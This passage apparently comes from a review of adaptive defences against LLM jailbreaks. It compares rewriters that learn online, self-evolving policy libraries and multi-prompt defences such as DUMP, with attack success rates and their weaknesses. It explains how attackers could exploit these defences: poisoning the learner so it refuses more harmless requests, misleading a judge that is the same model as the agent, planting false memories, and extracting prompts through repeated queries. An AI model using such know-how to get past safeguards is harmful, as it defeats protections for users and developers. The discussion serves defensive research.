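Here $S$ measures the similarity between the target's answer $y$ and a standard refusal, $\theta$ denotes the rewriter's current parameters, and $\theta_0$ denotes its parameters before deployment. The penalty, with $\alpha = 0.01$, keeps $\theta$ from drifting too far from $\theta_0$. Updates happen every five messages and include some of the original training data to prevent forgetting.

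An attacker who revises one prompt many times sends a stream of nearly identical messages, which would push the rewriter repeatedly in one direction. To prevent this, the method keeps a running average $v$ of past gradients and splits each new gradient $g$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it. The update uses

$$g' = \lambda\, g_{\parallel} + g_{\perp}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

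For example, if past gradients point along $(1, 0)$ and the new gradient is $(3, 1)$, the update uses $(0.03, 1)$, which is almost perpendicular to the past gradients.

Kaneko and colleagues ran up to five iterative attacks against each defended system, leaving the attack being tested out of the rewriter's initial training. The table shows the average share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled harmful. Its example of a fixed prompt is Defensive Prompt Patch, the evolved readable suffix by Xiong and colleagues.

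| | No defence | Defensive Prompt Patch | Rewriter, frozen | Rewriter, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 84% | 65% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94% | 68% | 55% | 32% |

The frozen rewriter is the cleaner test of transfer to a held-out attack, though leaving out PAIR while keeping its close relative TAP makes that test easier. The last column measures adaptation instead, because the rewriter keeps learning from the held-out attack during the test. Much of the improvement comes from damping repeated gradients. Without it, ASR on Llama-3 rose by 10.9 points, nearly half of the 23-point improvement from learning.

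Even with learning, about a third of the attacks worked, although the attackers were allowed few attempts. PAIR revised its prompt at most 20 times, and TAP tried at most 40 prompts.

A more basic weakness is that this defence learns only when the model refuses a request, whereas RPO trains on whichever attack makes compliance most likely. A successful jailbreak normally produces no refusal phrase, so it causes no update and may work again. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses do cause updates, which could make such refusals more common. An attacker might exploit this by sending many messages that mix a forbidden request with an innocent topic, making the system worse at answering other people's questions about that topic.

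The tests of usefulness would probably miss this. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity (how unlikely the model finds a good reference answer) on ordinary questions. On GPT-4o mini, it improved from 6.8 to 5.7 with the frozen rewriter, but only to 5.9 with learning. Perplexity doesn't count refusals, and ordinary questions rarely provoke them.

The paper reports that learning adds only a few milliseconds of delay and changes GPU and memory use by less than 5%. These figures seem too low to cover all the computation. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each update samples 16 rewrites and has the target model answer them. If updates after deployment do the same, one update every five messages means at least three extra answers per user message, not counting the replayed training data. The updates may run in the background, which would hide the delay, but a developer who pays for each call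 to a closed model would still pay for the extra answers. The researchers used eight H100 data-centre GPUs and acknowledge that the extra computation could be a problem for real-time systems.

### Learning from attacks that succeed

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite trigger. After an AI agent finishes a task, a judge model reads the full record. If the agent did something harmful, another model uses the failure to write a short policy on what to check for and how to respond. The system stores these policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. For each new message, it retrieves up to three relevant policies and the general rules above them, and adds them all to the system prompt.

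This is a readable defensive prompt that changes with both the input and time, and it leaves the model's weights alone. It resembles ICAG, which also writes rules in response to successful attacks, but here the attacks come from users instead of an attack agent. Le and colleagues tested it with two attacks that refine their prompts using the defended system's replies:

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
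|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% → 17.8% | 30.3% → 7.1% | 19.4% → 10.4% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% → 7.8% | 15.6% → 8.5% | 28.1% → 10.5% |

These results are more relevant to current systems than most of the evidence on RPO and PAT because they come from recent models and adaptive attacks. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo still had a 97.9% success rate against Llama Guard 3, a fixed filter. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell slightly on the AgentHarm benchmark, from 67.3% to 63.1%, and did not change on AgentDojo.

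The results still provide little evidence about unseen kinds of attack. The policy library starts empty on each benchmark and fills up as that benchmark's attacks arrive, so the system learns about the attacks it is scored on. Carrying policies from one benchmark to the next would have tested transfer directly, but Le and colleagues did not do this.

The defence also learns only after an attack succeeds and the judge detects it. In these experiments the judge was the same model as the agent, so a jailbreak that misleads one may mislead the other. Attackers could also target the stored policies. Le and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can plant false experiences in an agent's memory and affect its later sessions.

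Forgetting is a smaller concern when the system stores old policies as text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a guardrail model updated on ten attacks in sequence kept what it had learned about the earlier ones, which is somewhat encouraging for defences that change their weights.

### Several prompts instead of one

Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, mainly develop an attack that optimises a set of suffixes together, but they also turn the method into a defence called DUMP. Written for a set $D$ of defensive prompts, their objective becomes

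$$\min_{D} \sum_{x} \min_{d \in D} \; -\log p(y^{\text{no}} \mid x, d)$$

Because of the inner minimum, a prompt can fail on some attacks as long as another prompt in the set stops them. But the attack algorithm optimises each string on its own random batch of examples. If DUMP does the same, nothing in the training encourages each prompt to stop the attacks that the others miss.

DUMP trains on a fixed set of attacks, made by filling AutoDAN's human-written templates with harmful requests. In use, the system makes 50 versions of the user's message and keeps the least harmful one. When Hsu and colleagues ran AutoDAN against the defended system, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 72% on Vicuna-7B and from 91% to 80% on Mistral-7B. With SmoothLLM, also using 50 versions, the rates were 86% and 92%. DUMP's gains are modest against the family of attacks it trained on, and the researchers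 tested no other family.

They also didn't compare DUMP with a single trained prompt. They compared a single suffix with a set of suffixes only for attacks. Using one suffix for all requests succeeded on 6.7% of test requests to Llama-2-7B and 1.0% to Llama-3-8B. When they used a set of suffixes and tried the most promising one first on each request, the first attempt succeeded on 26.0% and 19.2%.

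Whether a set of defensive prompts beats one depends on how well the system chooses between them. Take the earlier invented case in which two specialist prompts, say for suffixes and role-play, each let through 10% of their own kind of attack and 80% of the other, while a compromise prompt lets through 30% of both. If the system picks the wrong specialist with probability $e$, attacks succeed at a rate of

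$$0.10\,(1-e) + 0.80\,e = 0.10 + 0.70\,e$$

This beats the compromise prompt only if $e$ is below $2/7$, or about 29%. An attacker who can make a role-play look like a suffix attack every time succeeds 80% of the time, and the developer would be better off with the compromise prompt. Drawing prompts at random avoids the need to recognise attacks, but the gain was much smaller in the earlier calculation for mixed strategies.

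DUMP's selection rule is harder to defeat, because an attack must get past all 50 versions. The same rule could also make the system refuse more harmless requests. If each version had an independent 2% chance of causing a needless refusal and the system always preferred a refusal, it would refuse $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of harmless requests. The real figure would be lower, because the refusals would overlap in practice. Hsu and colleagues don't report how often harmless requests get through.

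### What repeated queries reveal

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measure how much an attacker learns from each reply as the mutual information $I$ between what the attacker sees and the property the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds. They claim that an attacker needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

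This can't be right for a yes-or-no property. A reply that reveals the answer with certainty carries one bit and leaves no error, yet for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the formula requires seven queries. Their bound for a secret with $K$ equally likely values is sounder:

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

Suppose a system assigns each user one of 50 prompts. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, identifying the prompt takes at least 4.6 bits, or 46 queries if each reveals a tenth of a bit. Using 2,500 prompts would only slightly more than double that minimum, so enlarging the set is a weak way to keep the prompt secret.

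The experiments are more informative than the bound. Across seven models and three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. For attacks that learned from the replies, the number of queries was inversely proportional to $I$. Attacks that only paraphrased the request needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern.

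A limit of 100 messages could therefore stop many attackers who see only the model's answers, but few who can also read its reasoning. These attackers faced a target that stayed the same between queries. A defence that updates itself should make the replies they have already received less useful, but neither of Kaneko's two papers measures how many extra queries an attacker would need.
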